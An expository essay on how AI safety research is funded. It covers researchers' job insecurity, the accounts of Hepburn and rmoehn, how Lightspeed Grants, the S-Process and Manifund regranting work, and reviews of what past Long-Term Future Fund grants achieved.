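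One independent researcher in the United States answered that hardly any job is secure apart from a tenured professorship. The researcher argued that someone who gets a grant one year has good reason to expect another, because they will have gained a year's experience and better contacts. The researcher had left a previous job only after securing the first one-year grant and had always obtained the next grant well before the money ran out, but acknowledged that this was a sample of one.

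Another respondent thought the argument was too optimistic about first grants. A funder may pay someone to test whether research suits them even if it sees only a 20% chance that they will be excellent. Such a grant is weak evidence that the person will be funded next year, because the funder expects most of these tests to fail. A third person noted that American employees can claim unemployment insurance when they lose a job, while grantees generally cannot.

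In a separate post, a forum user argued that grants of two to five years would reduce paperwork for applicants and evaluators and let grantees plan further ahead. The user thought that job security matters more to people as they get older, and that grantmakers overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs. The user also suggested that security might be cheaper than higher pay, and argued that some people had to apply every year even though they had never had a grant refused and would probably return any money they did not need.

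This argument is convincing for researchers like John Wentworth, whom the LTFF funded repeatedly, because a funder learns little from another yearly application from them. It is less convincing for newcomers, since a funder that commits to five years can't use what it learns in the first year to decide whether to fund the rest. The LessWrong proposal for two-year grants dealt with this by having a mentor observe each person beforehand.

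Longer grants also leave some problems unsolved. One independent researcher wrote that funding was "definitely an issue" but that working alone was a bigger one. The researcher looked for collaborators to stay motivated, and still missed the help an institution gives with promotion, proofreading and design.

Another researcher, who had funding for a year or two, thought first grants were easy to get but that nobody had a plan for what came next, apart from a job at a large AI company. The same person criticised project grants, arguing that funders assume someone can leave their usual work for a year, finish the project and go back. In this researcher's view, a newcomer probably needs at least a year of study before they can do the project well, and after two years away may have lost their place in their old career.

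The researcher compared this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a lift once they reach town. Once there, he would have no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. An independent researcher who spends years helping the field grow is in the driver's position, because its funders have little reason to pay for work already done. The comparison is a little too bleak, since funders that want more people to take the same risk have a reason to treat earlier grantees well. But researchers can rely on that only if the funders still have money and the same staff.

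### Late decisions and a refused renewal

JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people enter the field. It ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its next grant, and Hepburn, by then burnt out, closed it. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the decision was late because the fund itself was short of money. Hepburn had also lost a chance of support from a donor who could have paid for a year of the organisation's work. The donor had hesitated because they took the LTFF's delay as a sign that the fund knew of some problem.

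The Long-Term Future Fund put some passing applications on hold. A commenter on its April 2023 report asked whether it had told the applicants, and mentioned having just spoken to one who knew nothing about the hold.

Hepburn argues in *Uncommon career advice* that uncertainty hurts applicants more than slowness. Waiting 85 days for an answer promised within 90 is easier to bear than waiting 35 days for one promised within 30. Knowing the average response time does not help much, because an applicant who has waited five days past it cannot tell whether the decision will come tomorrow or in another month. Hepburn lost sleep over when to send a reminder, not wanting to seem pushy to the person deciding whether the work could continue.

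Renewals were a particular concern. Someone Hepburn knew had worked on a project for a year on a grant, reapplied and was rejected. To describe how the rejection felt, Hepburn compared it to a job in which the employee never meets their manager, and after almost a year a different manager reads a written report and fires them without severance pay. Hepburn accepted that this may not be what technically happens, since the funder had agreed to pay for one year and did so.

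Funders could give grantees more warning that they may not renew a grant. Open Philanthropy at least sometimes warned independent researchers that it was unlikely to renew. A fund that leaves renewal open could decide several months before the money runs out, or talk to the grantee before refusing. Regular contact of the kind BlueDot now requires would also make a refusal less surprising.

Hepburn also wanted funders to fund a project properly or reject it. A small grant to "see how it goes" may keep a project going without giving it enough money to succeed, and the funder may then take the disappointing result as a reason to stop. This view conflicts with the LTFF's practice of making short grants and reassessing. A funder would have to decide whether a weak result was due to the researcher or the size of the grant, and none of the published write-ups explains how to tell.

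Hepburn mainly proposed returning to fixed rounds, each with its own budget and a decision deadline the funder could easily meet. A grantmaker replied that some of the most valuable grants needed very fast decisions, and that because some applications took far longer to evaluate than others, fixed rounds would delay the easy cases and force the fund to reject good but difficult ones. Hepburn acknowledged trade-offs, but thought separate funds should handle urgent and ordinary requests so that each could tell applicants what to expect. The LTFF's move back to rounds in early 2025 followed part of this advice.

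### A researcher who left

The fullest account from an individual who gave up is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by the LessWrong user rmoehn. He had spent four years in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, trying to become an alignment researcher, first as a research student and later while supporting himself with part-time work. Between January 2019 and January 2020 he had nine months of funding thanks to Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher. He then applied to the LTFF and another fund, and both turned him down.

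He had settled on $5,000 a month, or $45,000 for nine months. He noted that this sounds like a lot to a student but little to a software developer, especially one who has to pay for social insurance and save for periods without work. During the funded period he wrote software based on some of Christiano's ideas, read widely, drafted 23 possible research projects and ran experiments on one of them.

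He blamed only himself for the outcome. He wrote that his results were not clearly good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not built relationships with people who could vouch for him to the fund managers. He had only a bachelor's degree in computer science and was studying the basics of machine learning for the third time. He also admitted to wasting time, which he got under control only in early 2020. AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself during it.

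In notes he added later, rmoehn changed his mind about what had gone wrong. He first thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics. Nine months later he thought projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area and built on his experience. By either account, he needed several years of steady work, which fits Habryka's estimate better than the staff member's guess.

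A two-year grant in 2019 might not have changed the result. It would have given him more time to study, but he would still have been far from other researchers and unsure whether his work was useful. He said software was more satisfying because he could tell when it worked. He thought more feedback on his research would have helped, and that getting it would have taken time and relationships.

He did not leave the field completely. From October 2020 to January 2021 he coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp. A later comment on his LessWrong profile suggests that he now works with Ashgro, which sponsors projects that appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. A funder that checked on him in March 2020 would have recorded that he had left the field, although by that November he was helping to run the programme he had been unable to afford to join.

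### Who publishes an account

Both rmoehn and Hepburn wrote after deciding not to seek another grant for the same work, so they risked less by being frank than people who still depend on these funders. After AI Safety Support closed, several people told Hepburn privately about bad experiences with funding. Some had received grants more than once but had chosen not to reapply, and had left their work or the field. At least one had drafted a post about their experience but did not feel comfortable publishing it.

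Hepburn was likely to hear from unhappy people after writing publicly about a bad experience, and recognised that many more such conversations had taken place since the announcement. These conversations made Hepburn wonder at one point whether the LTFF did more harm than good. In the same discussion, Hepburn also reported always concluding that the fund should stay open, because it clearly did good that no one else was trying to do.

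Happy grantees have reasons to write about their experience or to let a funder do so. The American researcher who always got renewals was answering a request for advice, and Coefficient Giving chose the four people on its page. People who used a grant to try research, found it tolerable but unexciting and returned to their old jobs have little reason to write about it. If the staff member's guess is wrong, many of the people whose experience contradicts it are probably in that group.

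Hepburn found that people in Berkeley, where much of the field is based, sometimes described very different experiences of funding from people elsewhere. Hepburn had waited for a decision from someone on the other side of the world, and rmoehn lived far from any research centre and did not want to move his family. Both may have had more trouble with silence from funders and a lack of contacts than a typical grantee in California.

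BlueDot's terms mention a possible follow-up after the grant ends. If BlueDot asks every grantee the same few questions a year later and publishes the results, the totals will include people who would never write a post of their own and will show how many found work.

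## Lightspeed Grants and Manifund: how faster funding was run

JJ Hepburn thought uncertainty hurt applicants more than slowness. Lightspeed Grants addressed that uncertainty by promising applicants an answer within 60 days, in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023). The application form was meant to take one or two hours, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran the programme, held weekly calls where people could fill it in and ask questions. Applicants could request from $5,000 to $5 million, and the round had a budget of $5 million, mainly from Jaan Tallinn.

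Sixty days was not especially fast. Bergal put the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) median response time at 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund's mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a small number of applicants waited a very long time. A typical applicant would probably have heard sooner from the LTFF, but Lightspeed offered some protection against a very long wait.

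Applicants who needed a fast answer could ask for a "venture grant" and get a response within 14 days. Participants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) speculation programme made these grants on their own authority. The main evaluators then judged the results and raised or cut each participant's budget.

Habryka later recalled that Lightspeed had answered the urgent requests within two weeks and announced the main decisions at the deadline, or perhaps a week or two after it. A commenter remembered the main decisions taking much longer than expected but still thought Lightspeed had communicated far better than the LTFF.

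Lightspeed received about 600 requests for a total of roughly $150 million. Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the LTFF and SFF, and thought he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He said the round paid out about $10 million, and the SFF's announcement gives $9.62 million. That was nearly twice the original budget but about 6% of what applicants had asked for. Some of the money arrived late, so Lightspeed reversed several rejections.

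### How the S-Process divides the money

Habryka also wanted to stop what he called "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a project first. To prevent this, Lightspeed used the S-Process, which it took from the SFF. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains that the S stands for "simulation", because participants can try out many ways of dividing the money before they commit any.

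Each evaluator states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. In the SFF's version, the evaluators then vote on which topics to discuss first, discuss their views, and revise their figures.

Suppose a donor gives $30,000 each to three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Chloe. A researcher needs $30,000, and a training course could use $60,000. Ana and Ben rank the researcher first and the course second, while Chloe wants to fund only the course. Lightspeed's software would divide the $90,000 as follows:

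1. It works out what each evaluator would do alone. Ana and Ben each give the researcher $30,000, and Chloe gives the course $30,000.
2. Ana and Ben have both paid for the same $30,000 of research, so the software refunds half of each contribution. Each of them now has $15,000 left.
3. Ana and Ben put their refunds into the course. They overlap with Chloe there, so all three receive smaller refunds, which they also spend on the course.
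4. The software repeats this until the refunds are close to zero. The researcher ends up with $30,000 and the course with $60,000.

If the software had simply added up everyone's first choices, the researcher would have received $60,000, twice what they needed, and the course only $30,000.

Under this system, an application can be funded without a good average score. Chloe can spend her share on the course even if Ana and Ben think it is worthless, whereas at the LTFF their low scores might have led to its rejection. This should help researchers whose work divides opinion, as long as at least one evaluator with money to allocate likes it.

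The commenter who praised Lightspeed's communication thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a fund meant to be fast, because a delay in one part can hold up the whole round. Habryka replied that the speed came from the speculation grants, which a single person can approve. Lightspeed therefore had two routes, and only the slower one used the S-Process software.

### The grants Habryka offered as models

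Habryka chose seven past LTFF and SFF grants as his models.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Filan | $23,544 | 12 episodes of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research |
| MATS | $316,000 | Eight-week mentoring programme |
| Alignment Research Center | $72,000 | Retreat for the winners of a research contest |
| Robert Miles | $82,000 | One year of making videos and podcasts about AI safety |
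| Three founders of Manifold Markets | $200,000 | Four months' pay to build a forecasting site |
| Fund for Alignment Research | $524,000 | General research funding |
| RADVAC | $13,000 | Work on self-administered Covid vaccines |

Only two of the seven grants went to individuals, and they account for about 9% of the money. Both recipients were explaining alignment research to others. The list includes no one paid to do alignment research alone, although Habryka had recommended many such grants at the LTFF. The list probably reflects which results had impressed him most, and he told a reader that Lightspeed could also fund PhDs.

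The launch post warned that Lightcone, the evaluators or the donors might publish their evaluations. No review of Lightspeed's grantees has appeared, so its published lessons cover how to run a fund and offer no evidence about what makes a researcher succeed.

### What the round cost and why it did not return

Habryka later said Lightspeed had paid $20,000 to each of five evaluators and used roughly eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation, though he was drawing no salary when he wrote this.

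The evaluators' $100,000 was about 1% of the $9.62 million. Pricing all eight months at Habryka's rate adds $467,000 and brings the total to 5.9%, which is probably too high because other staff did some of the work. At a more ordinary rate of $150,000 a year, the total is 2.1%. Neither figure includes what Habryka described as large, diffuse effects on the organisation's attention. The LTFF allowed about 3% for running costs in its 2023 plan to give away $6 million in six months.

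These percentages are modest, but Lightcone struggled to find anyone to pay them. Asked why Lightspeed had not returned, Habryka said that funding was one of the main obstacles and that coordinating other people's donations did not seem to pay well. He thought sustaining further rounds would take about $500,000 a year. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it harder to distribute millions of dollars.

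Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund anything except Lightcone's work on the website LessWrong, and that this support also soon ended. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* largely supports his account. It lists two grants from October 2023 totalling $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

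### Charging donors for the work

Lightspeed has not run again under that name. Its successor, Lightcone Commons, instead charges donors 3% on top of their grants for the platform and 2% for the evaluators, with discounts for large donors. At launch, Habryka expected a first round of about $20 million, an estimate that later more than doubled. Without discounts, the platform would receive $600,000 on $20 million in grants, more than he had wanted for a whole year of Lightspeed.

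Under this fee, an evaluator who directs $1 million receives $20,000, the same amount that Lightspeed paid as a flat sum. The fee is the same whether the money goes to one organisation or to 20 researchers at $50,000 each. Assessing 20 researchers usually takes longer, so evaluators who care about their hourly pay have a reason to prefer organisations.

Lightcone Commons has tried to reduce the work too. A screening team rates and tags every application, and evaluators have AI tools to help. Unlike SFF evaluators, they don't have to look at every application. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, so that researchers get money sooner. If one of these people gives a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next full round awards to the researcher goes back into that person's budget for other grants.

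Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now announces that the first round's grants have been decided and links to a report on them. It is too early to tell whether the fees will cover the costs for long. The platform also depends heavily on a few donors. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that both men's wealth is heavily exposed to AI. If he is right, a crash in AI companies' value could reduce both contributions at once.

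### How Manifund's regranting works

Manifund argued in 2023 that a single regrantor needed less overhead than a committee and could decide faster. An anonymous donor provided $1.5 million for the first round, and Manifund invited requests from $1,000 to $200,000. By 2025, Manifund could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. Finding an interested regrantor may still take a researcher much longer.

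Manifund gives every grant a public page that lists the regrantor, the recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. It wanted the public to be able to comment and each regrantor to build a visible record. It advised people whose grants were unsuitable for publication to use other funders, such as the LTFF.

These pages can help a small project attract more money. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write an overview of AI safety research in 2024. Jesse Richardson writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that two regrantors quickly gave Leech $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member learned of the proposal through a forum post, and other donors gave $12,000.

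Publishing reasons also makes the regrantors' decisions less independent. Evan Hubinger was an early backer of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says two more regrantors then contributed because of his funding and endorsement. Four regrantors eventually supported the project, but they did not all judge it independently.

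Manifund also handles the paperwork for individuals. Many donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that generally pay only registered charities. A researcher without an employer would otherwise have to find a charity willing to receive the grant for them. Manifund receives the grant, signs the agreement and sends the money. The blogger Scott Alexander made the payments himself after his first grant round in 2021, concluded that "sending money is terrible", and had Manifund make them in later rounds.

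### How much goes to individual researchers

Manifund lists 146 grants totaling about $2 million for its 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026. The median grant was roughly $6,500, and more than a third were below $5,000. Several regrantors often contribute to the same project, so a researcher may receive more than one of these grants.

The list does not say which recipients are individuals. Judging by their titles, four projects clearly paid for one person's time:

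- $38,000 for general career support
- $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering
- $21,000 for "model tinkering" by someone called thebes
- $20,000 for three months' work on Inspect, a tool for testing AI models.

Together they received about 6% of the money. The real share is higher, because many projects with technical titles probably also belong to individuals. By comparison, four organisations (Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone and Apart Research) received $765,000, or about 38%.

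One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, the risk that an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. But his largest grant of the cycle was $25,000 to Lightcone, about half of his remaining budget. He acknowledged that this was not what he had meant to fund, though he thought Lightcone's events venue was worth supporting. That reason does not show whether he had run short of promising individuals or of time to find them.

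### Manifund's verdict on its own grants

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes the early grants Manifund considers best. Staff asked an AI system, Claude Cowork, to rank all the grants in hindsight and used six of its top eight. Two people on the list received money for their own research. Joel Becker paid Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, $7,200 for five weeks. Joseph Bloom, whom the LTFF had already supported, received $25,000 for six months of interpretability research.

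Manifund's boldest claim is that the $143,000 the four regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of the whole regranting programme so far. It calculates this by treating the grant as if it had bought shares in a company, and pricing those shares from Timaeus's later funding. Much of the increase comes from a $160 million grant to an organisation with which Timaeus had merged.

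The calculation shows that later funders thought highly of the group. It does not measure the value of the research, and it gives the first grant a lot of credit for success that might have come anyway. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money and that Manifund had helped it start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, thought the grant mattered more. He was fairly sure that having public backers had helped significantly in winning later funding.

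Manifund reasons that a few successes can justify the programme because most of the value of giving comes from rare hits. That may be true of the programme as a whole, but the retrospective does not describe the ordinary grants, so it does not help predict which researchers will succeed. Richardson was more willing to mention disappointments. He noted that Leech's overview had received about half as many LessWrong votes as the previous edition, that Leech had not produced a planned report for policymakers, and that Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who funded the overview, was less sure it had been a good grant.

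### Choosing grants or answering applications

In 2023, Becker asked why the LTFF found it so hard to recruit part-time fund managers when Manifund already had 16 regrantors and wanted more. Bergal replied that regrantors made the grants that excited them most, in their own time, while LTFF managers had to spend a certain number of hours each week on whatever applications arrived. Adam Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF and become a Manifund regrantor.

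Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* suggests that regrantors spend at least five hours a month, whereas the LTFF asked its managers for at least five hours a week. Manifund has run the programme every year since 2023 and asks donors to add 5% for its operating costs, which is $100,000 on a $2 million programme.

Bergal thought the LTFF could switch to regranting and that this might be easier to sustain, but she guessed that it would miss many of the good grants that came in through its application form. A manager had to decide on each application to the LTFF. Anyone can also post a proposal on Manifund's site, but regrantors can ignore it, which is a particular problem for newcomers whom no regrantor knows. Hubinger already knew Hoogland's work from mentoring him at MATS, and Nanda finds early-career researchers through his own mentoring.

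Funds that rely on application forms also miss some people. Long had experiments in mind but was unsure whether to ask for even a desk and access to AI models, so he might never have applied to a fund. Becker paid him to do research when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A regrantor who approaches someone this way also avoids much of the adverse selection that worried Gleave at the LTFF.

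Neither Manifund nor the LTFF has published a count of good projects its method missed. Manifund is considering a referral programme or a database of everyone in AI safety, which language models would search for people who should apply. Either might reach researchers the regrantors do not know, but a regrantor would still have to choose to fund them.

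## Reviews of what past grants produced

Manifund's retrospective focuses on the grants Manifund considers its best. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere instead tried in 2021 to judge nearly every grant from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something an outsider could find.

Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and drew his conclusions mostly from what came up. He followed up on only some grants. He didn't contact every grantee because that would have taken much more effort and because he wanted to see how much he could learn without doing so. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

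| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | about $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | about $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | about $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | about $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | about $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | about $35,000 |

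A reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant. He replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose stated in the fund's write-up or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

Eleven of the 23 grants did as well as expected or better, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Excluding six grants with very little information, the success rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%. With those six included, the rate could be anywhere from 48%, if they all failed, to 74%, if they all succeeded. The six were larger than the others on average, so the range by money is wider, from 41% to 76%.

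At first Sempere was inclined to treat silence as a sign of failure. After following up on some of the grants, he found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 48%.

Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which part of him found disappointing. His table does not support a figure that low, and he did not explain how he reached it. He may have meant the share of the money that went to successful grants, or he may have counted only the six grants that beat expectations, which are 35% of the 17 he could assess. The second definition would be harsh, because it would count grants that met expectations as failures.

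### Success rates and large wins

Sempere thought a low success rate might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter instead thought the results were so positive that the fund must be too cautious. Another pointed out that, apart from the six unknown grants, the results divided almost evenly between beating, meeting and missing expectations, and took that as a sign that the fund had judged its grants' prospects well.

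It is hard to choose between these readings without knowing how valuable each success was. Suppose 14 of one fund's 20 grants succeed and produce one unit of value each, while only two of another fund's 20 grants succeed but produce 20 units each. The first fund has a success rate of 70% and produces 14 units, while the second has a rate of 10% and produces 40. Sempere rated each grant against its own purpose, so the categories don't distinguish a modest success from an enormous one. One commenter noted that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total value, and that it could even be one rated "not as successful as hoped for". Sempere said that leaving out total value was one of the things he liked least about the review.

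Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at seven cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he wrote that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change, which he could not measure.

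The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, and that the centre then supported itself and moved its events online, where they drew 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, since the case for the centre looked much as it had three years earlier. In both examples the evidence was about activity and audience. Research grants are harder to judge this way, because a paper can be widely read without making AI safer.

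### Experience and unpaid work

Sempere observed that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. He thought this suggested a model in which people first pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He said the model had trade-offs but did not list them. A collaborator who had read the full review had a similar impression that people who had already provided value went on to provide more, and distinguished this from merely having a prestigious background.

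The finding is plausible and fits what the LTFF's managers looked for, but Sempere did not publish the numbers behind it. He could assess only 17 grants, so even a large gap might be luck. Suppose seven of nine grantees with relevant experience succeeded (78%), compared with four of the other eight (50%). Chance alone would give the experienced group an advantage at least that large about a quarter of the time.

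His method may also have favoured experienced people. Someone who has been publishing for years is easier to find online, so a brief search will turn up more of their successes. A newcomer's grant might have ended up among the six with very little information even if the work was equally good.

Even if experienced people succeed more often, a grant to them may achieve less, because many would have done the work anyway. For example, an experienced researcher might have an 80% chance of success with a grant and 60% without one, while a newcomer might have 40% and 5%. The experienced researcher is twice as likely to succeed with a grant, but the grant adds 35 percentage points to the newcomer's chances and only 20 to the experienced researcher's. Sempere's review covers only people who received money, so it cannot show how large this effect is.

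Also, not everyone can afford to work for free first. At the LTFF's typical stipend of $100,000 a year, six months of unpaid work is worth $50,000. People with savings, family support or a well-paid job that leaves their evenings free can manage this more easily than someone like rmoehn, who lived on part-time work. A fund that insisted on unpaid work first would select partly for wealth. It would also never hear from people who tried for a few months, ran out of money and gave up.

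A small paid trial can provide much of the same evidence. BlueDot's rapid grants go up to $20,000, so five of the largest cost as much as one typical year-long stipend. A funder could then offer longer support to the recipients who made progress. Some recipients, particularly those doing theoretical work, would need more than a few months to show what they could do.

### How far to trust one reviewer

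Sempere kept the rest of his assessments private. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that publicly judging their grants to be failures could make them feel bad or lead others to treat them poorly, which would be worse if the judgment was mistaken. He showed the full version to some of the LTFF's managers, and some of them said it was at least somewhat useful. Other readers cannot check his ratings or see which kinds of grant failed. At least one 2019 grantee offered to have their assessment made public.

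Sempere wrote a little later, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), that his LTFF review had contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. He put the number of grants at 24, although the table has 23. If each significant mistake misclassified a success as a failure or a failure as a success, the correct number of successes could be anywhere from nine to 13 of the 23, or 39% to 57%.

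The same article shows how much an assessment can depend on the reviewer's views. Sempere skimmed the past research of staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute, and classified about 14 of its roughly 23 researchers as "unaligned or unproductive". He reported that commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". A reviewer with different priorities might also have sorted the LTFF's grantees differently.

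Sempere also had a connection to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had awarded him $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of independent research, part of it on forecasting with Ozzie Gooen. Gooen, who was a guest manager in the fund's May 2021 round, suggested the review. This is a reason for some caution, but the review does not seem to favour the fund, because Sempere summarised the results less favourably than his own table would have allowed.

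Much of the money Sempere reviewed went to work unrelated to alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes grants for a one-day biosecurity summit, a two-year psychology postdoc at Harvard, and a research assistant to help with role-playing exercises on AI strategy. Only one of the grants Sempere reviewed was for upskilling, so the review offers almost no evidence on one of the main things these funders now pay newcomers to do.

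Commenters added that the LTFF of 2018 was quite different from the LTFF of 2021. The fund has since changed its managers and thresholds several times, so it now differs even more from the 2018 fund.

### Whether individuals did better than organisations

When a reader asked, Sempere said that individuals had performed better than organisations, though he noted that there weren't many organisations. He also said that individuals pursuing research had mostly done well in ways an outsider could see. His published tables don't separate individuals from organisations, so readers can't use them to confirm xccf's claim that independent researchers did better.

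So xccf had some support, but not much, because there were so few organisations that one different verdict could reverse the result. For example, if five of the 23 grants went to organisations and two of those succeeded, the organisations' success rate would be 40%, compared with 50% for individuals (nine out of 18). If one more of the five had been judged a success, the organisations' rate would be 60%.

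The two groups also had different tasks. A person can finish a promised literature review alone, while a new organisation may need to find staff and further funding before it achieves anything. Sempere judged each grant against its own purpose, so a higher success rate for individuals could mean that they set themselves easier goals, and it does not show that they produced more per dollar.

Sempere thought the less successful researchers had tended to have vaguer plans. But he noted that some people with vague plans had done well, and that he might have rated some plans as vague because he knew they had failed. He had the fund's explanations of its grants but not the applications, so he could not check how clear the original plans had been. Grants for conferences and workshops had generally produced the promised results.

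### The $100,000 video game

By 2024 few people seemed to remember the review. That June, Nicolae complained in *Review of Past Grants* (2024) that EA Funds published payout reports but little about the results of its grants. The main example was a $100,000 LTFF grant in July 2022 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game except in the fund's database. The company's only released game was a city-building simulator from 2020.

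Nicolae asked whether the grant was justified when the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and called for a thorough evaluation of past grants. Nicolae also claimed to have found many other cases, some even worse, including independent researchers who had not published any papers, but did not list these cases. One of the LTFF's managers asked for any record of these grants to compare with the fund's internal progress reports. Without a list, readers can't tell whether the game was a typical grant or an unusually embarrassing one.

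The manager who evaluated the game's application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again. The manager pointed out that the LTFF approved it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. At market rates, $100,000 would pay for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time, and most early-stage software projects fail. A colleague believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

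One critic accepted this kind of defence for career changes and for research that did not work out, but not for a digital product. Nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but a funder should usually be able to expect it to be finished. This is a good distinction, because failed research can still show that an idea was wrong, whereas an unfinished game teaches the public nothing. The distinction suggests that a review should record separately whether the grantee did the work, whether the work succeeded and whether it made any difference.

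The last of these is hard to establish even for a finished and popular product. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One LTFF manager knew of nobody who had gone into safety research because of it, and thought it had almost no traceable long-term effect. The manager who had evaluated the Lone Pine application knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Both relied on the people they knew, and the second manager acknowledged that a proper answer would require a survey.

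The LTFF had not paid Lone Pine in stages. A manager said the fund would probably try to tie payments to concrete criteria if it made a similar grant today, although agreeing on the criteria could double the time an application took. Grantees sent progress reports every six months. The fund's agreements often allowed it to recover money if progress was unsatisfactory, but the manager was reluctant to do so unless both sides had agreed in advance on what satisfactory progress meant.

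### The evaluation the LTFF commissioned

In the same discussion, one of the managers said the fund should publish more evaluations of past grants. It had commissioned some work of this kind but was "unhappy with the results". The manager did not say who had done the work or what was wrong with it. The manager hoped to prioritize a better solution in the second half of 2024, and the plan was to look separately at technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, communications, field-building and a few other areas.

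A funder can reasonably decline to publish a poor evaluation, but "unhappy with the results" could also mean that the fund disliked the findings. A short account of the method and its problems would have helped the next evaluator even if the fund had kept the findings private.

In August 2026, EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure without giving figures on its grants' outcomes. The fund's outgoing head wrote that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so the new team should not inherit the name. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund on the same day called the LTFF "highly impactful", also without data on outcomes. The LTFF made more than 820 grants over nine years, and the public evidence that it was highly impactful consists mainly of selected successes and Sempere's 23 ratings.

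The problem was partly a lack of time and partly the small size of the grants. One manager put the LTFF's average grant at about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed research on global health. GiveWell can spend months on a single grant, but the same effort at the LTFF would cost more than many of its grants.

A modest review would still have been affordable. One person in the discussion suggested spending 2% to 8% of the LTFF's budget on evaluation, or $800 to $3,200 for an average grant. At $50 an hour, even $800 pays for 16 hours of work, enough to read what a grantee produced, interview them and ask an expert. The same person doubted that donors would like their money being spent this way.

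In 2021, Jonas Vollmer suggested a cheaper option, paying $2,000 for any outside evaluation that received more than 120 points in votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, whatever it concluded. He wanted to avoid rewarding people for telling the fund what it hoped to hear. But the voters belonged to the same community as many of the grantees, and an inaccurate evaluation could still get enough votes.

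### What Giving What We Can evaluated

In November 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, published an evaluation of the LTFF. Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF and gave it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The evaluators thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing between them and plenty of room for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option. They wanted the LTFF to answer applicants faster and to keep more and better records of the reasons for its grants.

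The evaluation mostly assessed how the fund made decisions and whether those decisions looked sensible at the time. It did not measure what the grantees did later. A fund can decide carefully and still choose the wrong people, so the recommendation was only indirect evidence that the grants worked.

The evaluators also had very little time. In *Evaluation report*, a companion report on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, Townsend (2023) wrote that the team spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and internal discussion. He said that the field had few agreed measures of success and that experts often disagreed about whether a grant was good or harmful. The team saw the reasoning behind several of Longview's grants, but only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. The LTFF evaluation had similar limits, including conflicts of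 interest and restricted access to information.

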